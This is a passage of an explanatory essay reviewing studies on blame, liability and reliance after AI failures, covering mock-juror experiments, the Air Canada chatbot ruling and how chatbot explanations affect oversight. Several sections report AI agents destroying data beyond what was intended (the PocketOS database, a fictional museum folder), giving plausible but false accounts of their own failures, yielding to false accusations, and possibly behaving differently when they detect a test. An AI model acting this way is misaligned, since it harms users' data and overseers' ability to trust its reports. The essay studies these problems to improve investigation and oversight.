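In the bottom row, the victim gained 15 points and the user 10, so absolute leakage was 25 points. The victim's share was 13.2 points higher than rescaling would give and the user's was 3.8 points higher, a total of about 17. This participant also gave the deploying company 10 points less blame after the AI was removed.

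Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 AI-blaming judgments (73%). The increase went to the user alone in 31 of these, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), after excluding two in which the AI had received all the fault. Neither measure included very small changes.

The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people shift blame onto users and victims, because the 73% includes everyone who merely rescaled. In about 45 of those 71 judgments, neither the victim nor the user ended up with clearly more blame than rescaling would have given them. Also, about a quarter of the AI-blaming judgments concerned the kidnapping and diet stories, which the researchers had written so that the company deploying the AI was not a cause. Participants who declined to give the AI's share to the company in those stories were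 not excusing a party at fault.

The experiment also had no group that answered a second time with the AI still on the list, so it cannot rule out that some participants changed their figures because they had thought about the story for longer. No chatbot explained any of the failures, so the results cannot show whether a confession would have increased the AI's share or the leakage.

### What leakage can cost a victim

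Even rescaling can cost the victim money. Many American states reduce the victim's compensation by the victim's own share of fault. Some also make a defendant with at least 51% of the fault liable for everything the victim is still owed, which matters when the other defendant can't pay.

Suppose the author in the manuscript story lives in a state with both rules and the editor is bankrupt. If the deployer takes over the AI's share, it has 55% of the fault and can owe the author the full $90,000. If a juror rescales the shares instead, the deployer has 47% and owes $47,000. Rescaling, which looks neutral, costs the author $43,000. The author would collect $30,000 with the figures in the bottom row of the table.

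Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the whole amount owed from either. This would protect victims when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victims themselves.

One objection is that jurors might invent fault for a rich company to make sure the victim gets paid. The researchers tested this by telling some participants about rules that changed the payment at a certain threshold and showing them the resulting payments. Only 10 of 258 judgments then crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned of it.

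One person who crossed a threshold raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%. This person reasoned that the company might have promised to keep the manuscript safe, though there was no such promise in the story. Others who crossed a threshold also offered new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money. So people, too, can explain a judgment without mentioning what probably influenced it.

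The researchers also checked whether people who see AI as more humanlike assign it more fault. The correlations were 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and both could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals stayed below 0.30, which makes a strong connection unlikely. But the questions about agency and experience came at the end and concerned the AI systems participants used in daily life, not the one in the story. Two thirds of participants also gave the lowest possible rating on both experience questions, which left too little variation to test that correlation well. An explanation could still change how someone sees a particular AI, and therefore how much fault they assign it, without changing their view of AI in general.

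### Explanations given before the harm

An AI's explanation can also come before anything goes wrong. Suppose an app recommends a treatment and gives reasons, and a doctor accepts the advice. If the patient is harmed, people may blame the doctor more because the doctor could have noticed that the reasons were poor.

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) make a related argument that explaining an algorithm's decision after the fact, such as whether to give a person a loan, can misdirect blame in two ways. A system that offers reasons may seem to act on them, and so to be capable of deserving blame. The person it refused may also seem to have control over the result, although telling someone they lack collateral does not help them get it. Companies could use both impressions to hide their own part.

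They base their conclusion on earlier research, not their own experiment. They say little about people who accept an AI's advice, except that these users, being closer to the harm, may take on responsibility that would otherwise fall on designers.

Three of the researchers then tested how explanations affect blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. In the study on explanations, simple ones did not change how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. An openly discriminatory explanation, for example one based on race or gender, increased blame for the developers and users but not for the AI. The 2022 argument therefore did not hold for simple explanations.

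The mushroom experiments were closer to the doctor's case. In the first, Leichtmann and colleagues had 410 people classify mushrooms in 15 photographs with help from the app. For about half of the participants, the app also highlighted the parts of each picture that had influenced its classification and showed similar examples. Everyone then imagined following the app's advice and poisoning a friend, and rated blame from 1 to 7.

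| Party | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 4.15 | 3.72 |
| The participant | 5.34 | 5.53 |

The explanations reduced blame for the AI, the opposite of what the 2022 argument predicts. The small rise in self-blame could be due to chance. The second experiment tested three kinds of explanation separately, and none clearly changed either rating. Self-blame rose most when the app showed similar pictures, from 4.61 to 4.95, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

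Participants who thought they could have spotted the mistake blamed themselves slightly more, as the Path Model of Blame predicts. But they never saw an explanation for the mushroom that poisoned the friend, because that part of the story was imaginary. A better test would show people the poor reasons behind one harmful recommendation and let them accept or reject it. So far, there is only weak evidence that an explanation shifts blame to the person who took the advice. Lima and colleagues cite an early robot study with the opposite result, in which people blamed users less when the robot explained its mistake.

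### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) uses a hospital story to show how strongly a person's role affects blame. An AI that sorts incoming patients by urgency misclassifies one, who dies. In one version a nurse has to approve the AI's decisions, in another she steps in only when necessary, and in a third she has no control once the system is running. The 260 participants held her far more responsible in the first two versions than in the third, with almost no difference between the first two. They held the AI about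 equally responsible in all three, so the nurse's added responsibility did not reduce the AI's.

This does not prove that people treated her unfairly, since a nurse who can step in has some ability to prevent a death. To show that she was a crumple zone, an experiment would also have to vary what she could realistically have noticed, for instance by giving her either a minute or a few seconds for each patient.

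A second experiment with 520 people varied how well humans controlled the system. In the well-controlled version, the system responded to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and somebody understood its abilities and limits. When these conditions were not met, participants assigned more responsibility to the hospital's IT staff and its board, but no less to the nurse. The effects were modest, explaining about 2% and 3% of the variation in the ratings for the IT staff and the board. An organisational account of a failure may therefore increase the blame placed on people higher in the organisation without reducing the blame placed on frontline staff.

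Qiao and colleagues use Elish's phrase for the opposite arrangement, in which an AI protects a human. They describe a study of chatbot-assisted online conversations in which people could blame the chatbot when a conversation went badly and keep trusting each other. This may be harmless between two people chatting, but it is more serious when a company shifts blame to a chatbot after an expensive failure.

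### "User error"

Companies sometimes blame users rather than the AI when an AI failure occurs. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, cite a February 2026 Tom's Hardware story about reports that Amazon's AI coding tool had caused outages at its cloud business, AWS. Amazon replied that both incidents were user error.

That reply could be accurate. A person may have given the tool the wrong task or too much access, as people did in several other cases of deleted data. But "user error" does not explain why one user's mistake could interrupt a cloud service, or what should have stopped it. It also does not identify the user. If the user was an Amazon engineer, the phrase protects the coding tool's reputation, but Amazon is still responsible for its engineer, the permissions and the decision to use the tool there.

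The American insurer UnitedHealth has given a similar answer in a lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict. Families of patients who died allege that the company used it to refuse care that doctors had approved, knowing that 90% of its refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park use the case, which is still open, to show how institutions can hide behind an algorithm, but the company's defence attributes the decisions to its human reviewers.

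*Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) tested how the public reacts when a company blames its customers. The researchers showed 586 Americans a news story about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them.

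When the airline blamed its customers but expressed sympathy, its reputation averaged about 4.3 out of 7, whoever the news story had blamed. Without sympathy, the average was 4.0 if the story had also blamed customers and 3.5 if it had blamed anyone else. The researchers conclude that a sympathetic denial can significantly reduce damage to a company's reputation. But every participant read a denial, so the experiment did not test whether admitting fault would have worked better.

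### How the law assigns the chatbot's share

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for a real chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. But under the policy on a page of the airline's website that the chatbot had linked to, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but did not get the refund.

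Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said it amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. People often attribute that description to Air Canada itself. The tribunal considered the chatbot part of the website, and said it made no difference whether a wrong statement came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

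Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

In the terms of the mock-juror experiment, Air Canada tried to shift fault to both the AI and the victim, and the tribunal allowed neither. The claim was small, though, and the airline presented little evidence and did not say what kind of chatbot it had used. The ruling is a clear example of how to treat a chatbot's false statement about its own company's policy, but it is less useful for cases involving an agent that one company builds, another deploys and a third gives a task.

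Employment law offers a possible model for those cases. When an employee carelessly harms someone at work, the employer is usually liable for the employee's whole share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for owing the victim the full amount. If courts treated an AI like an employee, the deployer would also be liable for the AI's share, so jurors could assign any share of the blame to the AI without reducing the victim's compensation.

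The European Union treats AI as a product instead. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, released from 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company therefore gains little by arguing that its AI acted unpredictably, since the question is whether the product was safe enough. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. However, the directive covers lost data only if the data were not for professional use, so it would not have covered the rental bookings in the PocketOS database.

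Under rules like these, a court can require the company to pay even if a juror believes an AI deserves 65% of the blame for deleting a shop's records. In a 2022 paper, Lima and colleagues warn that rules far from public opinion may seem alien to the people they govern and slow the adoption of useful systems. For a victim, that may matter less than having the largest share of the fault assigned to an AI, which has no money to pay damages.

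### Blame as a clue to what failed

The usual objection to blaming an AI is that it makes the AI a scapegoat. Saying "the algorithm decided" can protect the engineers who designed the system, the managers who bought it and the officials who failed to regulate it. Killoran and Park acknowledge this danger, and agree that an AI cannot be responsible because it lacks moral understanding and cannot make amends. But they think institutions should study the public's blame of AI instead of dismissing it, because it can indicate what went wrong.

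Three kinds of complaint about AI failures call for different remedies. People who say "I don't know how it works" are reporting a lack of transparency and need a better explanation. People who say "I couldn't change what it decided" have lost control and need a way to intervene. People who say "it should never allow that to happen" are reporting a violation of a moral or safety standard, which may require new rules about where people can use the system.

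One mock juror blamed the AI because it had deleted data without asking. The juror had identified a missing confirmation step, which the company could easily have added in the story the researchers wrote. An investigator who dismissed the comment for treating the AI as a person would have missed a good suggestion.

However, Killoran and Park's work is a proposal, and they have not tested whether each kind of complaint leads investigators to the right failure. The Swedish television season shows the risk, since public anger would have sent investigators after an AI agent that was probably never involved.

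A chatbot's explanation makes public blame an even less reliable clue to what caused a failure, because people may repeat the explanation as their own judgment. If a chatbot says it was careless and thousands of readers then call it careless, their agreement adds no evidence. Blame is a better clue when it comes from people who saw the failure themselves and describe what they could not see, stop or undo. An investigator should collect those descriptions before showing anyone the chatbot's account, and then find out who could have made the chatbot ask for permission before acting.

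## What explanations do to reliance and oversight

After an AI failure, people must decide whether to keep using the system, how closely to watch it and what to change. An explanation can affect these decisions even if it doesn't change whom they blame. For example, a manager who blames no one for a deletion may still restore an agent's access because they believe its promise to be more careful.

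### Trust, reliance and correct reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they trust a system, and reliance by giving them advice and recording whether they follow it. Whether they should have followed it depends on whether the advice was right.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Correct reliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong advice | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

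*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance more broadly, as relying on language models beyond their warranted capabilities. This includes inappropriately delegating decisions to them as well as accepting wrong answers.

Measuring only how often people follow advice mixes correct reliance with overreliance. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The difference was not statistically significant, but participants were clearly poor at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. An explanation helps people supervise an AI if it increases how much more often they accept right advice than wrong advice.

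### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined how people's views of ChatGPT relate to their use of its advice. In the summer of 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken an earlier version of the quiz. It was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants were.

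Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 100, ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and guilt. The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher took it slightly less often.

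Stated trust did not always match behaviour. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more likely to be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Participants switched to ChatGPT's answer in 58% of disagreements, but their accuracy stayed at about 63%.

If the same pattern holds after a failure, users would keep relying more on a chatbot that said "I compared the two folders and misread a date" than on one that said "I panicked", whether or not either explanation was true. The study can't establish this because ChatGPT gave no explanations and nothing went wrong. The results are also correlational, so people who already found ChatGPT useful may have rated it as more intelligent for that reason. Colombatto and colleagues add that perceived feelings may matter more for advice on personal subjects, such as relationships.

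### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In experiments on reliance, an AI usually gives an answer with reasons, and participants decide whether to accept the answer. Explaining an answer differs from explaining a failure, but the results are still relevant because a user who reads "the folder was temporary, so I deleted it" also has to decide whether a plausible reason is true.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with responses from Theta, which Chen and colleagues later reused. Adding an explanation made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links to sources also increased acceptance of right answers, though by less, and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself,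 but only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of which were wrong. The table shows how often each group of 25 accepted them.

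| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

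Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures do not support such a sharp contrast. Written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so the gap between the two was as large as with two-sided arguments. People accepted wrong answers least often with two-sided arguments, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so chance could easily explain a seven-point difference.

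More worryingly, when participants found the written reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be right, but 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

In another experiment, explanations helped considerably. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With explanations from a language model, participants agreed with 89% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 63% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from 48% of its errors, compared with 28% without explanations. Overall accuracy rose from 49% to 73%.

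The type of question may explain the difference. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check an explanation against the text. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study often lacked the knowledge to check a step in physics or chemistry. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument, summarised in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), that explanations rarely improve decisions because they don't let people verify the answer. After an AI failure, people with the log are better able to check the chatbot's account than people who have only that account.

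Explanations do not always increase reliance. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment with 400 people choosing pension investments, found that adding a GPT-written rationale had no measurable effect on how closely they followed the recommendation. By contrast, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that text explanations persuaded people new to AI to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion 73% of the time, and that they switched from a wrong answer to a right suggestion 77% of the time.

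### Empty, incorrect and incomplete explanations

Even an explanation with no information can satisfy people. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested this with a program that recommended food, giving 30 participants a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. The sample was very small, but Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, also found that people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones.

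"It predicted likely words" is close to an empty explanation of a failure. If users react to it as participants did to the empty explanations, they may feel they have an answer and stop looking for the cause.

Incorrect explanations can do more lasting harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified birds with an AI's help. Deliberately wrong explanations made them less accurate, especially if they weren't experts. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, wrong explanations also made people worse at the task when they later did it alone. A false account of a failure could likewise mislead an engineer in the next investigation, although neither experiment tested this.

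Readers also struggle to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a moral scenario, and an AI's reasoning and verdict. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and added one type of error to the rest.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No added error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
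| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Participants noticed fewer errors when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", but they said they trusted the system about as much as before. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in reasoning that AI models had produced by themselves.

This is a particular problem for failure reports. A reader could find the PocketOS agent's confession coherent and never ask why a token for web domains could delete a database. An account can be coherent even if it leaves out permissions, so a reader has to know to look for them.

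### Whether to show a model's reasoning

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that chatbots should stop showing users their reasoning because it encourages people to let the AI judge for them. Written steps resemble a person thinking through a problem, so readers come to believe the system can reason. That belief alone does not make them defer to it, since they wouldn't trust everyone who can reason to calculate a drug dose. They defer when they also believe the system knows better than they do, and machines' reputation for precision and objectivity supports this second belief. The reasoning then looks like an expert's justification, even if it does not describe what produced the answer.

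Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism a "vehicle" for deference rather than its cause. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it was conscious. Lack and colleagues also cite a study in which some participants, shown medical explanations that contradicted known facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't".

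Their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and they acknowledge that the evidence outside medicine is largely anecdotal. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Palod and colleagues' results for written reasoning, where participants accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. The effect may depend on the reader. Lack and colleagues describe an experiment on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

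There is also a good case for keeping the reasoning visible, because people who can follow the steps may catch an error before they act on it. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed models' reasoning sometimes or often, though such a small, hand-picked group is weak evidence about ordinary users. Investigators also need reasoning written before a failure, because it is usually better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

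Lack and colleagues accept that written reasoning can make models more accurate and help people moderate the models' output, but they object to presenting it to users as an explanation. A company could address much of this concern by storing the reasoning with the log and letting users open it, rather than displaying it beside each answer as a reason to believe the answer. Investigators would still have the record they need.

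### What people do when a conversation goes wrong

Laboratory participants can usually only accept or reject an answer, but people using a chatbot can argue with it, correct it or give up. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines such responses in 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data and ran its own analysis tool, which used an AI model to label the conversations. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, saw only grouped results.

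*Friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. It includes vague requests and rounds of clarification, so this figure is not a failure rate. The model alone caused 38.6% of the friction, and the user alone caused 19.4%. Both contributed to the other 42%, typically when the user left something out and the model guessed wrongly.

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users took the initiative to resolve it. Some approaches more often led to clarification, refinement or learning.

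| Response | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenging the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asking clarifying questions and similar checks | 67.1% |
| All direct repairs, such as corrections and added information | 61.8% |

Users should probably challenge a chatbot's reasoning after a failure, but these figures are weak evidence for that advice. People who can challenge the reasoning may know more about the subject, and would have done well with another approach too. A productive outcome may also be incorrect. A chatbot that gives in to a false accusation, as ChatGPT did about the radishes, could leave the user feeling that they had settled the matter.

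The labels may also contain mistakes. The researchers tested each category on ten conversations from another collection, and the AI's labels initially matched their own 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until the labels matched perfectly, but they tested the changes on the same ten conversations, so the result does not show how well the AI labels new ones.

Shao and colleagues also found that users substantially reworked Claude's output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks, such as an important e-mail to a client, but in only 52% of those about high-stakes tasks, such as a legal filing. From consequential to high-stakes tasks, the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as closer scrutiny and later warn that it may weaken human oversight "precisely where it matters most". The data are compatible with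 both interpretations, because someone who asks Claude to explain a contract may be checking it or looking for reassurance. The experiments on explanations suggest that people are easily reassured by them.

The study leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, which can do more damage than a chatbot. The writer and professor Sam Illingworth applied its categories to 366 of his own sessions, including work with Claude Code. In *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (2026), he reports that when something went wrong, he told the AI so and left it to find the solution 71.8% of the time. He challenged its reasoning 1.5% of the time. He calls this "scolding without scaffolding". It is a common temptation after an AI admits a mistake, though one person's habits prove nothing about other users.

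### How an explanation can misdirect a review

An agentive account makes the agent's character look like the problem. If an agent "ignored" its rules, the obvious responses are to tell it off, add a stricter rule or replace it with a more careful model. Telling it off has little effect once the conversation ends, and PocketOS's agent already had a rule against guessing. A new model might help, but with the same token and the same missing safeguards, its first bad command could do just as much damage.

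Language models sometimes produce bad commands, but some tasks, files and instructions make this much more likely than others, and people can change those. A deflationary account can make the failure look like a normal part of using AI, so a manager may restore the data, warn the staff and carry on without looking for such causes.

An organisational account usually leads to the most useful repairs, since a company can withdraw a permission in minutes without understanding the model. But this account can hide a fault in the model. If an agent deletes a folder and the company responds by removing its permission to delete, the agent may still treat unfamiliar files as rubbish, and could later overwrite one or move it somewhere nobody looks. The developer may also never hear of a problem that affects thousands of other customers.

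These are predictions about how people will respond. None of the reliance experiments gave participants different explanations of the same failure and recorded what they then fixed.

### Reviewing a failure

Investigators reviewing a failure should first save the full session log, any written reasoning, the files as they were, the model's version and settings, and the hidden instructions from the developer or deployer. They should do this before anyone questions the agent further, because more questioning can erase older parts of the log. Logs from the hosting company or another outside service are especially useful because the model did not write them.

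Next, investigators need to know what the agent's permissions allowed it to do beyond what it did, who gave it those permissions, and which safeguard should have stopped the command. They can suspend dangerous permissions before they know the cause.

They should turn to the chatbot's account only after that, and treat it as one hypothesis among several. Comparing it with other accounts can help. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that false explanations lowered people's trust when they could rank several responses side by side. But agreement between accounts doesn't prove them right, because two chatbots may make the same plausible guess.

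People easily mistake agreement between an AI's assessments for evidence that its advice is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the two assessments agreed, even though the AI was set up to be right 75% of the time whether they agreed or not. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

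A manager whose bonus depends on an agent's output may prefer not to learn why it failed, so someone else should lead the review. An experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found a similar preference among participants who acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would repay. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal discrimination.

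Finally, investigators should rerun the task with the alleged cause removed, using an isolated copy with fake data and no working credentials. They need enough runs to allow for chance.

The events and numbers in this example are invented. A museum asks an agent to "quickly tidy up" a shared drive, and the agent deletes a folder of scanned letters called "temp_scans". The agent explains, "I rushed because you asked me to be quick." The museum's investigators suspect the folder's name also contributed, so they run several versions of the task 200 times each.

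| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent tried to delete the folder | Runs in which the letters were lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 (24%) | 48 |
| Without the word "quickly" | 44 (22%) | 44 |
| Folder renamed "letters_1890s" | 6 (3%) | 6 |
| Without permission to delete | 46 (23%) | 0 |
| With a different model | 30 (15%) | 30 |

The agent's explanation is poorly supported. Removing "quickly" lowers the rate by only 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6), so haste may have contributed a little but was not the main cause. Renaming the folder lowers the rate by 21 points (interval 15 to 27), so the misleading name mattered far more.

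In the other two versions, a different model would still have deleted the letters in 15% of runs, while removing the permission prevents every loss. But without the permission, the agent still tries to delete the folder about as often as before. The museum should therefore remove the permission immediately. It should then look for a way to make the agent open a folder instead of judging it by its name, and run the test again.

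Reruns have limits. If the original failure happens only once in 1,000 runs, 200 reruns have about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of showing no failure even if nobody has fixed anything, so a clean result would mean very little. Causes can also work together, so investigators may have to remove two at once. An agent may behave differently if it detects that the copy is a test. If the developer has since updated the model, the investigators may be testing a different system from the one that failed.

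### Evidence for the proposed remedies

Linking each statement to the log could make chatbot explanations safer. Readers could follow "I ran the deletion command at 14:02" to a line that software had recorded, and they could tell that "I rushed" was a guess because it had no link. The best evidence comes from similar tools. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool for linking an AI's claims about research to their evidence, also concludes from earlier studies that verifiable sources help people rely on AI correctly.

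Readers may ignore links to logs, however, just as users of Google's AI Overviews nearly always ignore links to web pages. Investigators have a stronger reason to check than someone doing a quick search, but a log is harder to read than a web page. Links to logs are therefore promising for reviews but less so for the general public.

Palod and colleagues' tests of two-sided arguments give some support for asking a chatbot to argue against its own explanation, though their groups were small. Doing so would also take little effort. At the museum, an agent asked for reasons to doubt that it had rushed might have mentioned the folder's name. Investigators would still need the reruns to find out whether the name mattered.

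Warnings and extra steps have mixed results. *PaperTrail* reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can reduce overreliance. Highlighting the words a model is unsure of can too, but it often slows people down and does not reliably improve correct reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* describes the same problem with measures that force people to think before accepting advice. People then accept fewer wrong answers but do not get better at recognising right ones. Such measures may be reasonable before an agent deletes a database, when a needless delay does much less harm than a mistake. They make less sense for hundreds of harmless commands a day, because people may begin to approve commands without looking.

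Another proposal is for explanations to name the people responsible for an agent's access and safeguards. None of these reliance experiments tested it, so the case for it is practical. Saying "the agent had too much access" doesn't assign anyone to fix the problem. If the explanation also names the person who can reduce that access, readers know whom to ask. The danger is that the explanation will name whoever was nearest when the failure happened and make that person a moral crumple zone. It should instead link each person to a decision they have the authority to change. The museum's report, for example, could name the head of IT as the person who controls the agent's permission to delete, rather than naming the archivist who typed "quickly".
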